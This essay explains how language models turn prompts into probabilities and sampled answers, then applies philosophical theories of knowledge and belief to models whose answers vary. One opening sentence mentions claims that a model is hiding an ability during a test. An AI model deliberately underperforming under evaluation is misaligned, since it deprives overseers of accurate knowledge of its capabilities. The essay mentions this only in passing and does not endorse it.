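# What it means for a language model to know something

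## How a language model turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks. People talk about them as they would a colleague, saying that they know the capital of Peru or don't know what happened last week. Developers and regulators make similar claims with higher stakes, such as that a model has unlearned how to make a pathogen, is hiding an ability during a test, or cannot do some task. All of these claims assume some account of what it is for a model to have a piece of information. One difficulty for any such account is that a person who knows the capital of Peru gives the same answer every time, while a language model asked one question twenty times may give four different answers, in fairly stable proportions.

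### From the prompt to a list of probabilities

The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science (Barolo, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Small models have a dozen layers, and some large ones have more than a hundred. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

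*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The network predicts the next token from a single vector, the last layer's hidden state for the last token, "in", so that vector must contain all the information the prediction uses. A good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one.

To get there, the network compares the final hidden state *h* with a learned vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that may be negative:

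$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. (Users do not always have the choice. As Barolo notes, OpenAI's GPT-5 stopped accepting a temperature setting.) In a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with a vocabulary of four actions and hidden states of only two numbers. The final hidden state is (1.0, 0.5), and the vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0) with a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three actions get 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax gives these probabilities:

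| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are, but not their ranking. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even at the lowest temperature in the table, "deny the request" has about a one in a thousand chance. Almost any answer, right or wrong, therefore has some probability under almost any model. If knowing an answer only meant having some chance of producing it, almost every model would know almost every answer.

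### From probabilities to text

After the network produces the list of probabilities for this token, a separate procedure called the decoding rule picks a token from the list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling chooses each token with a chance in proportion to its probability. The software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1 in the toy system, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.637 and "escalate the case" covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate the case". Some rules trim the list before drawing by setting the probabilities of some tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

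The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until a special end marker comes up. A token once drawn is therefore part of the input for all the later ones. If *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer of *L* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which with a prompt in front becomes:

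$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling token by token at temperature 1, without excluding any tokens, reproduces this distribution over whole answers exactly. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer. In an invented example, someone asks who painted a portrait, and the model's first token is "Jan" with probability 0.6 or "Rembrandt" with probability 0.4. After "Jan" comes "van Eyck" (0.4), "Vermeer" (0.3) or "Steen" (0.3), counting each surname as one token. After "Rembrandt" the answer either stops (0.9) or continues with "van Rijn" (0.1). Greedy decoding produces "Jan van Eyck", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. "Rembrandt" alone has a probability of 0.36, and since "Rembrandt van Rijn" is the same man,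 the two wordings together have 0.40.

Rembrandt is the modal answer here, meaning the one the model gives most often when different wordings of the same answer are counted together. The modal answer can change with temperature, even though the network stays the same. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution at each token separately, which raises van Eyck's probability to about 0.33 and lowers Rembrandt's to 0.31, making van Eyck the modal answer.

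Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes such a model as drawing the reasoning steps and the final answer together, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of just twenty tokens (Hydari and Iqbal). Testers instead estimate the probability by running the model many times and counting how often the answer appears, which leaves a margin of error. If the true rate is 0.35, a hundred runs will produce the answer between about 26 and 44 times in 95% of cases.

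Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and reported that a single output can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves. Before she had programmatic access to a model, one interviewee recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times.

### What "the model" refers to

So far, "the model" has referred to several things. It can mean the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training and stored in a file. It can mean the fixed computation that the network performs with those weights to turn any text into a list of next-token probabilities. It can also mean the sampling policy, which is the combination of weights, prompt and decoding rule that determines how probable each answer is. The probabilities that a sampling policy gives to all possible answers are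 its output distribution.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, notes that the term "language model" has blurred, and uses it to mean a next-token distribution paired with a sampling function. In one example, a model told to flip a coin puts 0.51 on "Heads" and 0.49 on "Tails". Sampling from this distribution gives a nearly fair coin, while greedy decoding with the same weights and prompt gives heads every time. Hydari and Iqbal call it imprecise to describe a model as inherently random, since the decoding rule introduces the randomness. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that sometimes follows "Harry" with "Potter" and sometimes with "Truman", without any change in the model itself.

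The meaning of a claim about a model's knowledge or beliefs depends on what "model" refers to. The working notes *naaps super short* point out that "model believes X" may be a claim about the weight matrices or about the probability distribution. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a third possibility, that these states belong to a virtual entity that lasts as long as a thread of conversation.

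In practice, the computation can vary slightly between runs. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times through a large open model under greedy decoding, which should have produced the same text every time. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all thousand texts were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the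 same effect in a smaller model, where one of four batches produced a different text from a run of the prompt alone, starting at the 58th token.

These differences only slightly weaken the idea of a stable output distribution. The Feynman texts first split between two wordings of the same answer, since Queens is part of New York City. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, which occur when a model gives substantial probability to each of two answers.

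### Changing the weights and reading the hidden states

Initial training sets the model's weights by adjusting them over trillions of tokens to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, first by training on sample instructions and good responses, then by raising the probability of responses that human raters prefer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that it adds to the layers.

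A user can also change what a model does without any training, by putting a few demonstrations (questions with their answers) at the start of the prompt. The demonstrations change the sampling policy, because the prompt is part of it, but Krishnamurthy stresses that they leave the weights unchanged.

Text is not the only evidence about a model, either. Anyone with access to the weights can record the hidden states as the network runs and train a linear probe on them. This is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight of its own, adds up the results and reads a property off the total. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and many false statements through the model, stores a hidden state for each, and fits the probe's weights so that true statements score high and false ones low. The probe never sees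 the statements themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. (What a successful probe has found is a matter of dispute, and experiments bear on it.)

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true statement scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1.

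### Four models and one question

This example uses four invented models with invented numbers. All four receive the same prompt, which asks a question with one right answer, R, and three wrong answers, W1 to W3. Each answer is a single token, and the decoding rule is plain sampling at temperature 1.

| | R | W1 | W2 | W3 | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
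| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The zeros and the one are rounded.) When a researcher runs the question through Model 4 with each candidate answer in turn, a linear probe on the model's hidden states scores R highest. Model 4 also answers R nine times in ten when the prompt includes a few demonstrations, all on other questions.

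Other decoding rules would produce a different table from the same weights. Under greedy decoding, Model 1 always gives R and Model 2 always gives W1. Model 3 has an exact tie, which software typically breaks by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so it might give R a hundred times out of a hundred just because of how the tokens are numbered. At temperature 0.5, Model 1's probability of R rises to 0.78. Model 2's probability of R stays at 0.35 while its probability of W1 rises from 0.45 to 0.58, and Model 3's probabilities don't change.

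Theories of knowledge were developed for people, who mostly give one answer to a question, and there are at least four ways to apply the idea of knowing to a language model. A model might know an answer when that is its modal answer, the one its sampling policy gives most often. Knowing might instead depend on the whole output distribution, including how much probability the right answer has and how the rest is spread over the other answers. Knowledge might also be in the hidden states, whatever the model goes on to write. Or a model might know whatever elicitation can recover from it, where elicitation is any change of prompt, sampling, thinking time or training meant to bring out what is already there. Whether each of the four models knows that the answer is R may depend on which of these definitions we use.

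## Theories of knowledge and belief applied to a system whose answers vary

Philosophers' standard starting point is that knowledge is "justified true belief". On this account, a person knows a statement *p* if *p* is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. This is hard to apply to Model 1 from the invented example, which gives the right answer R on 55% of runs and a wrong one on the rest.

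### Truth, belief and justification

The truth condition is easy to apply, because R is the right answer whatever the model produces. The belief condition is harder to apply. If every answer expresses a belief, then Model 1 believes R on one run and W1 a second later, having learned nothing in between. If the model instead has one standing attitude to the question, we need a way to infer that attitude from a mixture of answers.

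*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) studied the belief condition by giving language models different kinds of evidence and measuring their confidence. The models were highly confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant. Conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered confidence and accuracy. An ideal reasoner would ignore irrelevant evidence, so the models' confidence is at best a rough counterpart of belief.

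Justification can also vary between runs. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach R by a sound argument on one run and by a bad one on the next. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) classes cases in which a model acts correctly but explains its action wrongly as epistemic luck, meaning that the success is only accidentally connected to the truth.

Luck is also the main problem for the traditional account. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases of justified true belief that hardly anyone would call knowledge. In a later example from Roderick Chisholm, a man sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep happens to be standing out of sight. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he is right by accident.

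### Reliability and safety

Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman's work in the 1970s, dropped the requirement that believers be able to give reasons. They count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned about, but denies that the models can justify that information by reflective standards. A reliabilist could therefore credit such a system with knowledge, which would be ruled out for anyone who requires reflective justification.

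Whether a process counts as reliable depends on how it is described. With the same weights, Model 1 answers this question correctly 55% of the time when sampled at temperature 1 and every time under greedy decoding. If the model gets 95% of similar questions right, then "answering questions of this kind" is also a fairly reliable process, even though the model is weaker on this particular question. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution for people either. For language models, the description has to include at least the decoding rule.

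Safety theorists, among them Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, hold that a belief is knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong. They test this by considering situations very similar to the actual one, in which the believer forms a view on the same question in the same way. If the view is false in some of those situations, the actual belief is too lucky to be knowledge. The man in the field fails this test, because the sheep could easily have wandered off and left only the dog.

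Sosa also distinguishes success through competence from success by luck, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* notes. When Model 1 answers R, both competence and luck seem to be involved, because training raised the probability of R to 0.55 and a random draw then selected it.

### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. They count a model as believing *p* if it assigns *p* high confidence relative to the alternatives. They compare it with the alternatives because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They also define a stronger state, belief⁺, with three conditions:

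1. The model believes *p*.
2. The model believes every *q* that follows from *p*.
3. The model believes no *q* that implies that *p* is false.

The table lists the five definitions and the share of each profession that agreed or disagreed with a plain-language version of each. It includes only the figures that appear in the paper's text.

| Definition | Condition for a model to know *p* | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
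|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | *p* is true and the model believes⁺ it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| j-knowledge (justification) | *p* is true, the model believes it, and the belief or the inference to it is partly interpretable | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| g-knowledge (knowledge as basic) | The model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| v-knowledge (intellectual virtue) | *p* is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agree | 57% agree |
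| p-knowledge (prediction) | The model probably tb-knows *p* and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Some of these translations are loose. The paper credits j-knowledge to Robert Nozick, whose best-known theory drops justification and requires beliefs to track the truth. It credits g-knowledge to Williamson, who holds that nobody can know a falsehood, but the "knowledge bank" condition doesn't mention truth. None of the five simply requires reliability or safety, although varying answers matter most for theories that do.

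The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. Of the 105 respondents, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. They rated each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement. The wording may have affected some results. The statement for tb-knowledge left out the requirement about logical consequences, so philosophers who rejected the statement may have been rejecting simple true belief. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the statement for p-knowledge misled some people.

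When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that language models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying yes. The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so the 34% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if they had been a random sample. The survey is from 2024, so it concerns much weaker models than today's.

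Fierro and colleagues tested the definitions on a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with greedy decoding. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the researchers concluded that the model did not tb-know that platypuses are mammals. It did j-know this, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain step by step. It also p-knew it, because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs holds for most mammals.

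The verdict on tb-knowledge seems too harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalization with exceptions, like "birds fly", in which case there is no contradiction. And if knowing *p* required believing everything that follows from *p*, humans would have no knowledge either, since nobody believes all the consequences of any claim.

Greedy decoding also hides any variation between runs. Model 2 presumably doesn't believe R, since it gives R a probability of 0.35 and W1 a probability of 0.45. Model 1 gives R 0.55 and its closest rival 0.25, but the definitions set no threshold for high confidence, so it is unclear whether that is enough for belief.

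### Three theories of belief

All of the five definitions except g-knowledge require belief, so it matters what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out three main theories of belief.

Dispositionalists, such as Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus, hold that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act as if *p* were true, given one's desires and other beliefs. Model 1 acts as if R were true on 55% of runs, so it has part of this pattern, though a disposition can be present without showing. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of the theory allows for borderline believers, who have some but not all of the relevant dispositions. These include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view a model without consciousness could be a borderline case at most.

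Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent makes good sense of its behavior. The obvious interpretation of Model 1 is that it is 55% confident in R and wants to answer correctly, but a rational agent like that would answer R every time. If the four answers had chances of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 of being right, always choosing R would succeed 55% of the time, while drawing answers in those proportions would succeed only 39% (0.55² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05²). An interpretationist therefore has to attribute the variation to the decoding rule or accept that this kind of interpretation fits the model poorly.

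Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes *p* when it has an internal state that represents *p* and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Varying answers are less of a problem for this theory, because the same internal state could underlie all of them. The clearest cases are what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call language agents, which combine a language model with a file of plain-text memories. They suggest that such an agent believes *p* when its memory file contains a sentence stating *p*. That sentence stays the same from run to run, even if the model's answers about *p* vary.

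Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They worry mainly that a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different outputs, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

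Neither reply works well when the prompt stays the same and only the random sampling differs. If each run creates its own agent, twenty runs of one question would create twenty agents that start in the same state and disagree only because of a random number. A wish to please the user doesn't explain why the model gives the same user R on one run and W1 on the next.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

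In his 1966 paper *Knowledge—by Examples*, the philosopher Colin Radford argued that a person can know something without being sure of it or believing it. His example is Jean, a French-speaking Canadian who takes a quiz on English history. Jean is sure that he knows none of it and thinks he is guessing, but he gets several answers right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. He once learned these dates and has forgotten doing so.

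D. M. Armstrong replied in 1969 that Jean does believe it, but unconsciously. Either way, Jean's low confidence doesn't show that he lacks knowledge. Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence, so by their standard Jean would fail every definition of knowledge that requires belief.

The example is persuasive because Jean also gets more answers right than guessing would explain, and he gets them right because he once learned them. If he had picked 1603 at random, nobody would say that he knew it. The same evidence would help with a language model that gives the right answer a modest probability. We can check, over many questions, whether right answers appear more often than the guess baseline (the rate expected from a system with no information), and whether the advantage comes from something in training. Model 3 gives all four answers a probability of 0.25, as guessing would,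 so its occasional right answers are no evidence that it has learned anything.

Jean also differs from Model 1 in that Radford doesn't describe him giving a different date on a second quiz. If Jean had answered 1603 on Monday, 1588 on Tuesday and 1625 on Wednesday, the claim that he knew the date all along would be much weaker.

### The argument from nearby wrong answers

The safety condition leads to a general argument that models whose answers vary do not know them:

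1. A system knows that *p* only if it could not easily have formed a false belief on the same question by the same method.
2. A language model's method of answering a question is to draw an answer from its output distribution.
3. The answer that it draws on a given run is what it believes on that run.
4. If wrong answers have a substantial probability, a slightly different random number would have produced one.
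5. A slightly different random number is something that could easily have happened.
6. So if wrong answers have a substantial probability, the system does not know that *p*, even on the runs when it answers correctly.

Model 1 illustrates the fourth premise. When its answers are listed in the table's order, a draw of 0.54 gives R and a draw of 0.56 gives W1.

It is hard to say what counts as substantial. The software could easily have drawn any other number, so even a very unlikely wrong answer was in some sense a close possibility. Many philosophers similarly hold that you don't know your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, because your number could easily have come up. But on this strict reading, a model that samples from its whole vocabulary would not even know that two and two make four, since every token has some probability. A defender of the argument could avoid this by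 setting a threshold, such as one error in a thousand, but safety would then be much the same as reliability on a single question. Model 1, with an error rate of 45%, would fail any reasonable threshold.

The second premise makes knowledge depend on the decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, the answer is not drawn at random, so the argument no longer counts against Model 1, even though its weights are the same. That is acceptable if knowledge belongs to the whole sampling policy, but odd if it belongs to the weights. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee safety either, because a slightly different prompt is also a nearby possibility. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a rewording with Hamburg.

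A related argument, which doesn't rely on a definition of knowledge, uses inconsistency as evidence about a model's abilities. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call it the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. A model with some ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of those tasks, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes.

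Their main reply uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system has the internal resources to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The software may split the word into three tokens, so the model has no direct access to the letters, and its failure is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. This kind of excuse is convincing only when there is independent evidence for the obstacle. With sampled answers, the decoding rule is an obvious candidate because it comes between the network and the text. Whether it explains the wrong answers depends on the third premise, that the model believes whatever answer it draws.

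### Chance in the report and chance in the belief

A historian who knows that Elizabeth I died in 1603 might have a faulty keyboard that replaces the 3 with an 8 nearly half the time. Her typed answers would vary as much as Model 1's, but she would still know the date, because the fault affects what she types and not what she believes. Someone who read only one of her notes would be worse off, because that note could easily have been wrong. The same is true of a person who relies on a single answer from Model 1, whether or not the model itself knows the answer.

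In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) develop this distinction for credences, or degrees of belief. They think it plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. If a model has credences, they are presumably in its weights, while its answers also depend on settings that a user chooses.

Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*. If the answers are 40 David Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, a researcher might infer that the model is about 40% confident in Fincher, the right answer. But a different temperature would change the counts, and top-p sampling with a very low *p* would make nearly all the answers the same. Temperature 1 is a natural choice because training typically uses it, but researchers would still have to choose a sampling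 method. They add that nobody has explained why these frequencies should reliably reflect a model's credences.

When an answer is a single token, randomness enters only when the decoding rule selects that token. Apart from small rounding differences, Model 1 is therefore in the same state before it answers R as before it answers W1, and nothing inside it has changed that could count as a change of belief. This undermines the third premise, but it doesn't show that the model believes R. The fixed state could be like the historian's settled belief, or it could be one of indecision.

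A model that reasons in writing before it answers is different, because an early random choice can lead one run towards R and another towards W1. By the time the model answers, its hidden states may differ considerably between the two runs. If it has a belief about the question by then, that belief is partly the result of chance.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a way to test whether a model's mistake comes from a wrong internal state. In their example, a model gives a plural verb to a singular subject. A researcher checks whether a probe reads the subject as plural from the model's hidden states, then changes those states so that the probe reads it as singular, leaving other information intact. If the verb also becomes singular, that is some evidence that the wrong internal state caused the mistake.

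The same test could compare runs of a reasoning model that end in different answers. If the states represent R just before the model writes W1, the fault is probably in the report. If they represent W1, and changing them to R changes the answer, the fault arises before the report. When the answer is a single token, comparing runs is useless because their states are the same, and the test can only help to show what that one state represents. The test also assumes that the probe has found a representation of the answer, and checking this requires separate standards for internal belief states.

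Another test, which needs only the model's text, is to ask for the same fact in different ways, such as an open question, a true-or-false question and a task that depends on the answer. The historian would reject "1608" if asked about it directly, and would use 1603 to work out how long Elizabeth reigned. If Model 1 does the same with R, its wrong answers look like reporting errors. If its answers vary about as much on all three tasks, it is more likely to be undecided.

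Some variation occurs because a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways, and it reflects neither indecision nor errors of reporting. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* tries to separate this variation from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge by comparing a small model with a larger one. Where the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is almost certain, the small model probably lacks some information. Where both are uncertain, the text may allow several continuations. The method depends on the quality of the large model, because gaps in its knowledge can be mistaken for text that allows several continuations.

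### Questions about the world and questions about words

Applying these theories to a language model assumes that it can have beliefs about the world, which some philosophers deny. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer to "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" would not be the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For Shanahan, a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, without literally knowing anything.

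On this view, varying answers reflect variation in what people write rather than wavering belief. If a quarter of the people who write about a question give the same wrong answer, then a probability of 0.25 for that answer is an accurate prediction. A model's distribution could reflect people's mistakes even if the model had all the information it needed to correct them.

Shanahan distinguishes the bare language model, which he thinks is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs, from the larger system built around it. He thinks a complete chatbot could have beliefs in principle, but that a simple one doesn't because it can't check its words against the world or against other speakers.

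Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", make a similar argument. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, since some grasp of physics helps to predict the text of a physics book. As evidence of such representations, they cite a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's internal states with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the internal state for a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. However, Othello is much simpler than the world, and later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules, some of which conflict.

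Grzankowski and colleagues examine the argument that talk of a language model's beliefs is unnecessary because the model "only predicts the next token". The argument requires that explanations based on prediction compete with explanations based on belief, and that the ones based on prediction are better. They doubt both claims. Describing someone's neurons doesn't obviously rule out explaining what they do by their beliefs. And "it predicts the next token" applies equally to every output a model could produce, so it doesn't help predict which tasks the model will get right.

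These replies rebut the claim that a system trained to predict words cannot have beliefs. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats a training objective as a complete account of what the trained system does. They add that it leaves out fine-tuning, which has other aims. But the replies don't fully answer Shanahan's point about checking words against the world. The best answer to that comes from newer systems, such as the coding agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe, which write a program, run tests on it and revise it when the tests fail. These agents check their output against something outside themselves, which a simple chatbot answering from memory does not do.

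Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner survey the range of positions. At one end, some treat talk of a model's beliefs as a mistake or a useful fiction. At the other, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ordinary conversations with models already justify such talk. David Chalmers takes a middle position and proposes looking for "generalized" attitudes that resemble beliefs without sharing all the features of human ones.

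Grzankowski and colleagues defend another modest view. They use "F-belief", after Fodor, for an internal state that represents *p* and has the causal role of a belief, even if it lacks much of what goes with belief in people. A model could have an F-belief that the answer is R and still give W1 on many runs, provided the state has enough influence on what the model does elsewhere.

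## Knowledge as the most likely answer

The quickest way to judge whether a model knows something is to consider only the most likely of its possible answers. On this view, a model knows that *p* when its most likely answer to a question that *p* answers is right. Much research already uses this test. Fierro and colleagues cite a 2019 study that counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and they list many later papers that did the same.

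### Three readings of "most likely"

The phrase "most likely answer" can mean the text that greedy decoding produces, the single most probable sequence of tokens, or the modal answer, which is the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings. Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a string, and *a* is an answer, treated as the set of strings that express it. "Arg max" means whatever makes the expression after it largest.

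$$\text{Greedy text:}\quad y_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \text{ at each step } t$$

$$\text{Most probable string:}\quad \arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{Modal answer:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_{y \in a} P(y \mid x)$$

In an invented example, someone asks a model who wrote the poem "Ozymandias". The right answer is Percy Shelley. The model's first token is "John" with probability 0.35, "Byron" with probability 0.25, and "Shelley" or "Percy" with probability 0.20 each. The model always follows "Percy" with "Shelley", and it follows "John" with one of three surnames.

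| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| John Keats | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| John Milton | 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 |
| John Donne | 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 |
| Byron | 0.25 |
| Shelley | 0.20 |
| Percy Shelley | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding starts with "John" and produces "John Keats", while the most probable complete string is "Byron". The most probable answer is Shelley, because two strings that name him have a probability of 0.20 each, for a total of 0.40. Only this last reading, which adds the probabilities of strings that give the same answer, implies that the model knows who wrote the poem.

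The most probable string is the worst of these guides to what a model knows. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used an exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, a small open model. That response was the empty string for 70.7% of the instructions. In two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was still empty for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts.

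This can happen even in a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2<sup>100</sup> equally good abstracts, and that a share ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common pieces of junk instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2<sup>100</sup>, and each piece of junk has a probability of ε/10. Once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10<sup>−30</sup>, each piece of junk is more probable than any single good abstract. The problem is smaller for questions with one short answer, and most of LLaMA's non-empty results came from such questions.

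String probability is also a poor way to choose among a model's answers to one question. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared repeated answers to the same prompt and found that the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Votes weighted by string probability often did worse than unweighted votes.

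Counting answers estimates the most likely answer, which makes the pooled reading the most plausible of the three. But someone has to decide which strings express the same answer, and Reif and colleagues note that text has no agreed units of variation. Even the string "Shelley" could mean Mary Shelley. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. In a pilot with questions in English, the number of facts counted as known rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 when the grading software accepted alternative names.

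### The case for the view

This view usually gives a plain yes or no about whether a model knows something, so nobody has to work out what a 55% chance of answering correctly means for belief. The most likely answer is also the one a rational guesser would give.

Greedy decoding also makes the verdict reproducible, apart from occasional rounding differences. Verdicts from single random samples are much less stable. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models fifty times on several benchmarks. For one small Llama model, the best and worst runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, differed by 18.6 percentage points.

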